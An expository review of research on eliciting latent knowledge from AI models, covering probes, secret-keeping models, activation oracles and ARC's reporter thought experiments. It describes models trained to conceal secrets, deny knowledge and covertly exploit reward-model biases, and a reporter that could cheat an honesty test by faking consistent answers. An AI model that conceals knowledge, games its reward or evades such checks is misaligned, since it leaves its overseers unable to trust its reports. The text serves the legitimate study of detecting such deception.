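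The researchers next inserted a conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation became negative. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. A lie detector based on this probe would have missed the change, because the probe's readings changed along with the model's answers.

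It isn't clear that the model's beliefs had changed. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that the model was playing a role. If so, the direction for factuality tracks something closer to "true according to the character now speaking", which matches the truth when the character is an honest assistant.

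The experiments can't rule out that the model still holds the facts in a state the probe didn't find. They cover only a few conversations, and the probe read the activations after an answer had appeared, so the results don't show whether those states affected the choice of answer. But they show that a probe can pass a test designed to separate truth from the expected answer and then fail in a new setting.

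The effect was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter one and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore represent truth more consistently across different kinds of statement but also adapt more readily to a role, which would make their truth directions more reliable in only one respect. *Did you lie?* similarly found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt called for the lie, but much worse when training had instilled it.

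*Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) proposes to measure how the internal representation of a fact changes with wording, format, context and language, without using labels or the model's answers. This could expose a probe that works in only one setting. Stability alone wouldn't identify truth, because a model's representation of what people believe could be equally stable.

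### Strange correlations

ARC's report describes a test that requires no labeled cases and checks how a reporter's answers fit together over many of them.

Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Let $X$ be something the vault sometimes does, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. $X$ is the first step in corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this, so given $X$ it assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to the vault protecting the diamond. A human can see when $X$ happens but doesn't know what it does, and assigns 1% to each.

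For simplicity, we treat tampering and protection as independent, and we assume that the footage looks safe if either happens. The human's predicted rate of safe-looking footage in cases with $X$ is then $1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$, and the predictor's is $1 - 0.51 \times 0.99 = 49.51\%$.

The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond, and $0.49 \times 0.01 = 0.49\%$ for both together.

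When the forecast footage looks safe, the human simulator reasons as the human would: either tampering or a successful defence must explain it, and the two are equally likely. The simulator's overall figure for tampering is therefore

$$P_H(\text{tampering} \mid \text{looks safe}, X)\times P_A(\text{looks safe} \mid X) = \frac{0.01}{0.0199}\times 0.4951 \approx 24.9\%,$$

where $P_H$ is the human's probability and $P_A$ is the predictor's. The figure for a safe diamond is the same. For both together it is

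$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0199}\times 0.4951 \approx 0.25\%.$$

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |

ARC's report gives 0.5% for the human simulator's chance of both, which seems to be a mistake. In a footnote, the report calculates the 25% for tampering by multiplying the human's 50% estimate once the footage looks safe by the predictor's 50% chance that it will look safe. Multiplying 0.5% by that same chance gives 0.25%. The argument still holds, because either figure is far below 6%.

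In a thousand cases with $X$, the human simulator would report tampering about 249 times and a safe diamond about 249 times, but both only two or three times. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect about 62 cases of both. The direct translator would report both about five times, which is what we would expect from its other answers.

The human simulator's answers have this odd pattern because the human underestimates how often the footage will look safe. The human expects it to look safe in 2% of cases. If that were right, the simulator's judgements over all the cases would average out to the human's original beliefs, in which the two events are independent. But the footage looks safe in half the cases, and each time the human has to choose between the same two explanations. If it looked safe *less* often than the human expected, the two answers would be positively correlated instead.

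Developers could therefore penalise a reporter during training whenever its answers show the correlation that human error would produce. The real events might also be somewhat correlated, for example if the vault had the resources to fight off the robber or corrupt the camera, but not both. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator would still show a larger negative correlation in such cases. The test depends on people being able to notice $X$, which Christiano and colleagues admit might take a lot of work.

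### How a bad reporter could pass

A reporter could learn to hide the pattern without learning to answer truthfully. In ARC's sketch, the reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It then looks for a property $X$ of the current case and a pair of claims whose answers will be suspiciously correlated when $X$ holds. It works out the direction of the correlation and adjusts its answers the other way, while keeping its predictions about the footage the same. It repeats this for as many pairs as needed.

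In the vault example, the reporter can remove the suspicious correlation just by reporting "both" more often. If it does so in about 17% of the cases where the footage looks safe, and divides the rest equally between the two explanations, its overall figures become 28.9% for tampering, 28.9% for a safe diamond and 8.4% for both. The correlation disappears because $0.289 \times 0.289 \approx 0.084$. But when the footage looks safe, this reporter puts the chance that the diamond is safe at about 58%, compared with about 2% according to the predictor.

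ARC worries that cheating could even score better than honesty. If the penalty rewards answers for being correlated in the opposite direction from the human simulator's, a dishonest reporter can add any amount of that correlation, but a direct translator must report the correlations the predictor finds.

It may be hard to make this kind of cheating too slow to be worthwhile. To determine which way to adjust its answers, the reporter has to find where the human's expectations are wrong. The obvious way is to run the huge predictor on many examples, which is slow, but a much smaller model might be enough. ARC imagines a predictor a trillion times the size of the human's Bayes net, and an intermediate model only twice the size of the human's. If the intermediate model is good enough to expose the human's mistakes, the reporter can run it many times and still use far less computation than a direct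 translator.

The cheating reporter matches the relations between honest answers without getting those answers from the predictor's internal model of the room. An experimenter could reveal this by changing the diamond's location in that model while holding the forecast footage fixed. The direct translator's answer should then change, but the cheating reporter's should not. This test requires knowing which of the predictor's internal states represent the diamond's location, even in burglaries unlike any that people understand.

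## What happens when experimenters plant the hidden knowledge

Nobody can score a method for eliciting latent knowledge on ARC's hard cases, because nobody has the right answers. Experimenters can get around this by planting the knowledge themselves. They train a model so that they know both what it has learned and what it will say instead, then test whether a method recovers the truth.

### Wrong answers for Bob

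In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open language models, all small by today's standards, on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic mistakes when it names Bob. For example, Bob calls a city northern if it lies east of Greenwich, so a model answering for Bob puts Sydney in the northern hemisphere. Bob also accepts sums whose first digit is one too high.

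The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's questions, where the model's answer is the correct one, so a probe could have learned to track either the model's answer or the correct answer. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

A harder version of the test comes closer to ELK. The researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where "hard" meant things like larger numbers or less populous cities. If $A$ is the chance that a probe ranks a true case above a false one, the share of the gap it recovers is

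$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor, 0.53, is the score of a probe trained to follow Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between them.

Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, recovered 54% when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions, including the hard ones that nobody could label in practice. That is disappointing, because using unlabelled hard questions was supposed to be its advantage.

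The results also depended on which layer was probed. Early layers carried little information, middle layers gave the best results, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of questions the probe was trained on, which doesn't require labels for Bob. They also built an anomaly detector from the probes' readings on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of 0.95, so it could often be used to flag an untrustworthy answer, though not to supply a better one.

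The probes recovered a signal for one yes-or-no answer. How the model uses that signal probably varies between tasks. The model has to work out something like the true sum before it can give Bob's answer about a sum, but it needs only the longitude to give his answer about a hemisphere. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere task, so the model had apparently kept information about latitude that Bob's answer didn't require. Changing the activations along some of the probes' directions affected outputs, but no experiment tested whether changing one answer led to appropriate changes in others, as it would in a structured model.

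The question in the hemisphere prompt is whether Bob *thinks* the city is northern, so the "wrong" answer, read literally, correctly reports Bob's opinion. The experiment is therefore quite good evidence that a probe can separate the facts from one mistaken person's view. Because Alice is always right, the experiment doesn't show whether a probe can also separate the facts from what Alice would say.

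### Models that use a fact and deny it

The models in the Bob experiments give wrong answers but don't conceal anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. The *Taboo* models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without stating it. Each *User Gender* model gives advice suited to either a woman or a man but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The third family receives an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as one to reply in three sentences, and follows it without revealing it.

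The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For instance, a Taboo model asked to give hints about a word of its choice should keep picking the secret word. All three families did about as well on such tests as an ordinary model with the secret written in its prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor. Given the type of secret, it had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Another model graded the instruction guesses by how close they were in meaning to the real one. A method's score was how much its information improved the auditor's success over having the prompt and response alone.

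One internal method gave the auditor the words that the model's middle-layer activations would produce if the network stopped there, and another gave it the component features of those activations. Both helped in most settings. The same methods didn't help when applied to the original models, before experimenters added the secrets, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the auditor was learning about the secret-keeping model, not just benefiting from extra hints.

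External methods use only a model's input and output text. The best ones took advantage of the model having learned to keep its secret mainly in its usual role in a conversation. On direct questions about the secret, these methods raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction, much higher than with the internal methods. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models in that test.

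Cywiński and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the internal methods' weaker results, which is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The activations during the refusal may then not contain the secret, so a probe could not detect it there even though it is still in the weights. Most of ARC's discussion avoids this problem because the predictor has to work out what happened to forecast the footage. The problem could still arise if the owner asked about something irrelevant to the forecast.

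In each family the secret is a single fact or instruction. The experiments recover it, and the models' behaviour shows that they use it. But the researchers didn't alter the activations they had read to see whether the hints or the advice changed to match, so the experiments don't show whether the models rely on those activations when they use the secret.

### Training a model to read activations

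The methods so far produce a score or a list of words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so it resembles ARC's reporter much more closely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. The questions covered the instructions behind a conversation, whether a text had some property, and what words came before or after it.

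To feed in an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the prompt, after rescaling it to the same size:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The researchers then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński's benchmark, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. The oracles recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, and the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

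In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food and board game, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. An untrained reader got about 5% on the open models.

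Part of the reason for these low scores may be that training planted the facts without producing a structured representation for an oracle to find. The open models answered more than 80% of direct questions about the people correctly, yet did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. If a model can name Maria's favourite food but can't say whether it is pizza, it seems to have learned a response to one kind of question rather than a representation of Maria that it can use in several ways.

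The oracles may also be inferring their answers from nearby text instead of reading hidden knowledge. An activation may contain enough information to reconstruct that text, and a capable reader can answer many questions from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a model given only the input text matched or beat activation readers on several common tests. Questions about the invented people avoid this problem, because a name alone doesn't reveal a favourite food. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that reconstructed text explained many of the oracles' apparent successes elsewhere. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and the oracles made things up when pressed for details.

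Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tackled these faults mainly by changing the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about the second, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part. With this and some smaller changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks still did no better than simple linear probes.

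They also found that the oracle's answers are more reliable when repeated attempts agree. On one secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall. In the cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time, but these were only 19.4% of cases. This could be useful to an auditor who can leave most questions unanswered.

### Descriptions without an answer key

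Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already have. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of that requirement. One model turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and a second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

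$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big].$$

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers started both models off with Claude's summaries of text, which kept the descriptions in normal English. The finished systems captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations but made many false claims about the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable.

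One test of planted knowledge used a model that Anthropic researchers had built with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

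An auditing agent with the descriptions could discover the motive without seeing the model's training data. Typically it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that identified this as a known bias of reward models. Breaking the activations down into component features revealed the tendency to add chocolate but not the reason for it. The descriptions thus linked a particular quirk to a general explanation, but they did not help the agent find many more quirks, and the general explanation appeared only when the researchers read a layer near the middle of the network.

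The describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. The agent found what it was looking for, but its success is weaker evidence about what the activations contained.

### A second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use such shared weights directly. They add a small set of weights to a model and train them to review its answers honestly. They turn the added weights on only for the review, so the weights can't affect the model's normal behaviour when it answers. A stronger model writes the training reviews, with access to information that an outside reader of the answers wouldn't have.

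The test used a Llama-3.3-70B version of the model with the invented biases. Half of the answers exploited a bias.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the added weights | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest reviewer, added weights on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
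| Honest reviewer, added weights on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The reviewer's explanations sometimes named the particular bias, as in "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Nothing would lead an ordinary model to write this, because the bias is fictional. Another reviewer did equally well, at 96.0%, after training that left out every topic close to exploiting rewards, which suggests it had not just learned to spot this kind of misbehaviour.

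This is good evidence that the method can reveal planted facts that the model had learned to conceal. It is weaker evidence about what the model was doing when it wrote an answer. The best reviewer processes the whole conversation again with altered weights, so it doesn't read the activations that produced the answer. The version that does read them scored lower. A reviewer that remembers the list of biases could also recognise one in the text, whether or not that bias caused the answer. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in making their training data, since nobody knows what the model "was actually thinking".

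The ordinary Llama model also had no practice at reviewing, so part of the gap between 72% and 96% may come from practice rather than hidden knowledge. The named biases are harder to explain by practice.

### Asking for a better overseer

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* plants a fault in the feedback rather than hidden knowledge in the model. Each training example comes with a description of the overseer who will judge it. After training, the developers describe a better overseer than any in the training examples and hope that the model will behave as if that overseer were judging it.

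In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with the user earned $s$, a number that described how easily the overseer could be swayed. Training used values of $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and the overseer described in the test had $s = 0$. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the overseer. That average combines six training runs in which the method worked well and three in which it failed.

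In the other experiment, a model was trained on political articles with a stated slant and then had to write for an "unbiased" overseer. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without the descriptions. Before the slanted training, the model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases. The method therefore limited the damage from bad feedback but didn't make the model more even-handed than it had originally been.

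The addition result is weaker evidence about ELK than it may seem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the model received more reward for honesty than for agreement, and training included many such cases. In ARC's hard cases, no overseer can reward honesty more than agreement, and a model given the description of an ideal overseer might respond by imitating a very thorough person. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show what kind of internal state, if any, the description led the model to use.

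### A check that begins with the answer

*MechELK*, by contrast, works entirely inside the model and includes a step meant to separate knowledge from correlation. In *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the method first looks for features that differ between the correct answer and the wrong ones. It then verifies each feature by pushing the activations a small distance $\epsilon$ along the feature's direction $v$, first forwards and then backwards. If $y^*$ is the correct answer, the score is

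$$\frac{P(y^* \mid h + \epsilon v) - P(y^* \mid h - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

The method counts a feature as genuine knowledge if it scores above 0.15. Finally, it steers the model along the verified directions and records the model's new answer.

The verification rules out features that have no effect on the output, which an ordinary probe can't do. But it doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because the procedure takes the correct answer as an input and looks for ways to make it more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a push that raises the probability of the correct answer from 28% to 32% scores 0.2 and passes, even if the model gives a wrong answer 60% probability both before and after the push. Someone who entered a wrong answer as $y^*$ might well find directions that pass too.

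Park and colleagues' formal definition of latent knowledge has the same weakness. It requires only that some linear reading of the activations rank the correct answer first. With four possible answers and thousands of numbers in each activation, there is almost always a linear reading that ranks any chosen answer first. The test of the probes on the quirky models was fairer because it used questions whose labels had not been used to find the probes.

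The reported average accuracy of 84.7% therefore partly measures how well one can steer a model towards an answer one already has. It also doesn't match the six individual results, which average 83.4%. For contrast-consistent search, the stated average is 78.5%, but the six results average 74.0%. A useful control would be to run the whole procedure with wrong answers in place of the right ones and compare how often it "found" knowledge. The method recovers a signal that can influence the output, but it may have created some of the reported effect.

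### Whether planted knowledge is like ordinary knowledge

A model learns most of what it knows gradually from many kinds of text, but it learns a planted secret from a short burst of training on one subject, which may leave an unusually obvious trace. In an earlier draft of the work by Cywiński and colleagues, internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the Taboo models' secret word because the models had trained on little else. The researchers then mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, but they still warn that secrets arising in ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find.

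Mixing in other material is a sensible but partial response. It removes a trace that would show up on any topic, without making the secret any more like knowledge the model has used in thousands of contexts.

Planted knowledge could also be harder to recover than ordinary knowledge. The Taboo training strongly suppresses the secret word, and the facts about invented people didn't carry over when the question changed. A method's success or failure on such a model therefore doesn't prove that it would do the same on ordinary knowledge.

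The objection is weaker for the quirky models. They presumably learned most of their arithmetic and geography in pretraining, and the experimenters mainly planted Bob's mistakes. But fine-tuning also trained them to give the right answers for Alice, which may have made those answers easier to read.

Another difficulty is that researchers need an answer key to tell whether a method works, so they deliberately choose facts that people can check. Mallen and colleagues respond by training the probe without labels for hard questions and using those labels only to score the results. This imitates ELK reasonably well, but people can still check the harder questions, such as sums with larger numbers, whereas ARC worries about burglaries that rely on physics no human understands. The test also can't include cases where the best-informed person is wrong, because the researchers couldn't score them.

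Researchers can instead study beliefs that nobody planted and look for indirect checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations and found that the model seemed to take the user for a Russian speaker well before it began to reply. The descriptions led them to guess that its training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers. They could check this guess separately, and they later found such data.

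The researchers also examined whether the same model suspected that it was being tested, which can't be checked against an answer key. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often during tests than during real use, and generally less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In seven of sixteen evaluations, the descriptions mentioned it in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never voiced it. These results go in the expected direction, but they don't establish how strongly the model believed anything, because a state that registered only that the text resembles a test would probably change in the same way.

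## How much of the answer comes from the translation?

A researcher needs some procedure to turn a network's activations into words or numbers, and that procedure may contribute part of the answer. For example, a simple probe could read longitudes from the table network described earlier, but their scale came entirely from two constants that the researcher chose. A more powerful procedure could produce an answer that was never in the network.

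A procedure can also be too weak. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions a dispute of this kind about Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to read the board from the model, because linear probes for black and white discs did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe works well if it looks for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. The earlier linear probes had done badly because they looked for the wrong categories, even though the board was easy to read.

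### Testing a probe on random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the safeguard of random labels mentioned earlier. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech (one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random category, which it keeps wherever it appears. These categories reflect nothing about language, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's category. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

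| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large non-linear probe does almost as well on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they are more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

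Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the answer came from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

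Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat that control.

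In ELK, the worry is that the reporter will take the shortcut of simulating a person. To test whether it is powerful enough to do this, one could train a copy of the reporter to imitate an imaginary observer with arbitrary beliefs. If the copy succeeded, the reporter would be capable of acting as a human simulator, though it might not be one.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Control tasks concern what a probe can read. To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene on its activations. Interventions also depend on a translation, because an experimenter who wants to change "the diamond's location" first has to decide which activations stand for it.

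*Causal abstraction* makes this precise. A network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm. The experimenter chooses a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that rewrites the activations $h$ as two lists of numbers:

$$\phi(h(x)) = \big(u(x),\, r(x)\big).$$

Here $u$ stands for one of the algorithm's variables and $r$ is everything else. To give input $x_1$ the value that the variable has for input $x_2$, the experimenter swaps in $u(x_2)$ and converts back:

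$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(u(x_2),\, r(x_1)\big).$$

The rest of the network then runs from $h'$. The intervention counts as a success if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, one can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The proof covers swaps between values that real inputs produce, and makes five assumptions:

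1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

An example shows why these are enough. The sentence "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm for such sentences has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing that variable should change the answer to "Ben". Every sentence produces a different pattern of activations, so $\phi$ can identify the sentence from its pattern. Each name is also the output for some pattern, so $\phi^{-1}$ can return a pattern that produces the name the algorithm gives after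 the change. The map in effect looks up the answer and the network only outputs it, so nothing in the network needs to record who the giver is.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also works in practice. Using this task with Pythia, a family of small open language models, they trained non-linear maps to match the models to the algorithm. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. For the largest model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

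A network that only looks up stored answers could therefore pass for one that compares coordinates if the experimenter's map was flexible enough. This weakens the case for *causal sensitivity* whenever someone has trained a powerful map to make the interventions succeed. It is less of a problem for the taxi experiment by Beckmann and colleagues, because they computed the direction for each intersection by averaging activations instead of training it to produce the right turns.

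One safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those it learned from. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map did badly. They describe the match their theorem guarantees as an extreme form of overfitting. The trained maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, though, so testing only on new sentences would have missed the failure on new names.

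Another safeguard is to allow only simple maps, but these can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) found a linear map under which the subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map had combined two unrelated features so that together they behaved like the hypothesised variable. More restricted maps, which could only rotate the activations, avoided such results but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. As of 2025, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is some reason to prefer linear maps, but researchers who mostly use linear maps would be slow to find an exception.

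### Cells, counts and moving objects

For ELK, the question is whether training would find an honest translation if one existed. Christiano and colleagues work through this question in detail for the Game of Life, a simulated world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

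In ARC's version, people live in this world but see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain the counts in terms of objects. A "D", for example, has size 5 and moves diagonally. If one is at position (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it to be at (5, 11) at step 34. When the counts are too confusing, they just call a region "active" or "stable".

The predictor has learned the real rules. It assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Let $P_A(c)$ be the probability it gives to a history $c$. Someone asks whether there is a D at place $l$ at time $t$.

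A D is really a particular pattern of five live cells. The direct translator looks for that pattern in each history and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it:

$$T = \sum_c P_A(c)\,\big[\text{the cells of a D are at } l \text{ at time } t \text{ in } c\big],$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

The human simulator reduces each history to the counts that people would see. It then works out which histories of *objects*, $h$, a person would infer from them:

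$$S = \sum_c P_A(c) \sum_h P_H\big(h \mid \text{counts}(c)\big)\,\big[\text{a D is at } l \text{ at time } t \text{ in } h\big].$$

Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 10% to a history in which a D crosses from one block into the next, and 90% to a history in which five cells die out in the first block just as five unrelated cells come alive in the second. The counts are the same in both, and a person who saw them would be 99% sure that a D had crossed. The direct translator answers 10%, while the human simulator answers $0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.99 = 99\%$.

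The direct translator needs a dictionary that lists the cells of each object, whereas the human simulator needs the human's rules for how objects move, collide and decay. The dictionary entry for a five-cell D is short. If a D had a million cells, its entry could need a million items, but the human's rule would still be little more than "a D moves diagonally". ARC assumes that the human's rules grow more slowly than the number of cells. Under that assumption, the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, is more complicated than the human simulator once the objects are large enough.

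The direct translator also becomes slower than the human simulator. To find a D, it has to check every cell in the pattern, while the human simulator works from the counts. ARC assumes that people would count over larger areas if the objects they cared about were larger.

A million-cell object made by repeating one small part would have a short dictionary entry, so the argument requires objects without such regularities. ARC needs only one such case to be possible, so the example doesn't show that real networks resemble it.

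### Penalties for bad reporters

A direct translator and a human simulator can do equally well on the training questions, so a developer might add a penalty $R$ that favours the honest one:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the answers} + \lambda R,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When both reporters answer perfectly, the penalty decides between them.

The obvious choice for $R$ is complexity, but whether this favors the direct translator depends on the predictor. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. The Game of Life shows how the translator can still end up more complex, because the human's model has a fixed size and the translation can keep growing as the predictor does. If a predictor represented the world as atoms or fields, reporting how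 many people are in a room might require a very long translation. A preference for simple reporters would then select the human simulator.

Penalising computation time looks more promising to ARC. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a direct translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to infer a conclusion from the footage every time. The penalty favours the direct translator only if the training questions require difficult reasoning that it can avoid. Questions that neither reporter can answer don't help, and the meaning of an encrypted message in the footage might be one of these. ARC leaves open the possibility that a clever choice of questions would make the direct translator faster than the human simulator.

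A third penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor produces the forecast footage last, and an honest reporter shouldn't need it to determine where the diamond is. ARC therefore proposes to penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

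Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen rips on camera, because a person's belief would depend on that. The penalty for waiting therefore favours the direct translator.

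In ARC's counterexample, the thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "Yes" as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. People are right in the training cases, so this shortcut causes no mistakes there. If it ever saves time, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will miss the theft.

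The bad reporter in this case still has to detect signs that the diamond is safe, so it contains something like a direct translation. ARC finds that encouraging. If people knew which shortcuts a reporter used, they could search for a translation that works well alongside them and then remove the shortcuts. But in general, nobody knows the shortcuts in advance.

ARC also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator resembles a dictionary for one language and would produce gibberish with any other predictor, while a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage in the same format. But a human simulator could store a description of its predictor and output nonsense with any other. This adds little to the reporter if the description is short. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, take three lines, however many cells there are.

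Each penalty, like the test for strange correlations described earlier, makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, but none rules one out. Preferring a simple or fast reporter helps only if honest translation is simple or fast, which depends on how different the predictor's concepts are from ours.

### When the concepts don't line up

The Game of Life is a clear example of *ontology mismatch*, since each object that humans recognize corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. ARC considers mismatches in deep physics useful for simple examples but unlikely in practice. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, such as forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes.

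ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the network's reasoning correspond to nothing people would recognise as a concept. Large language models contain some structures that researchers understand and many they don't. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether identifying the right correspondence was 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

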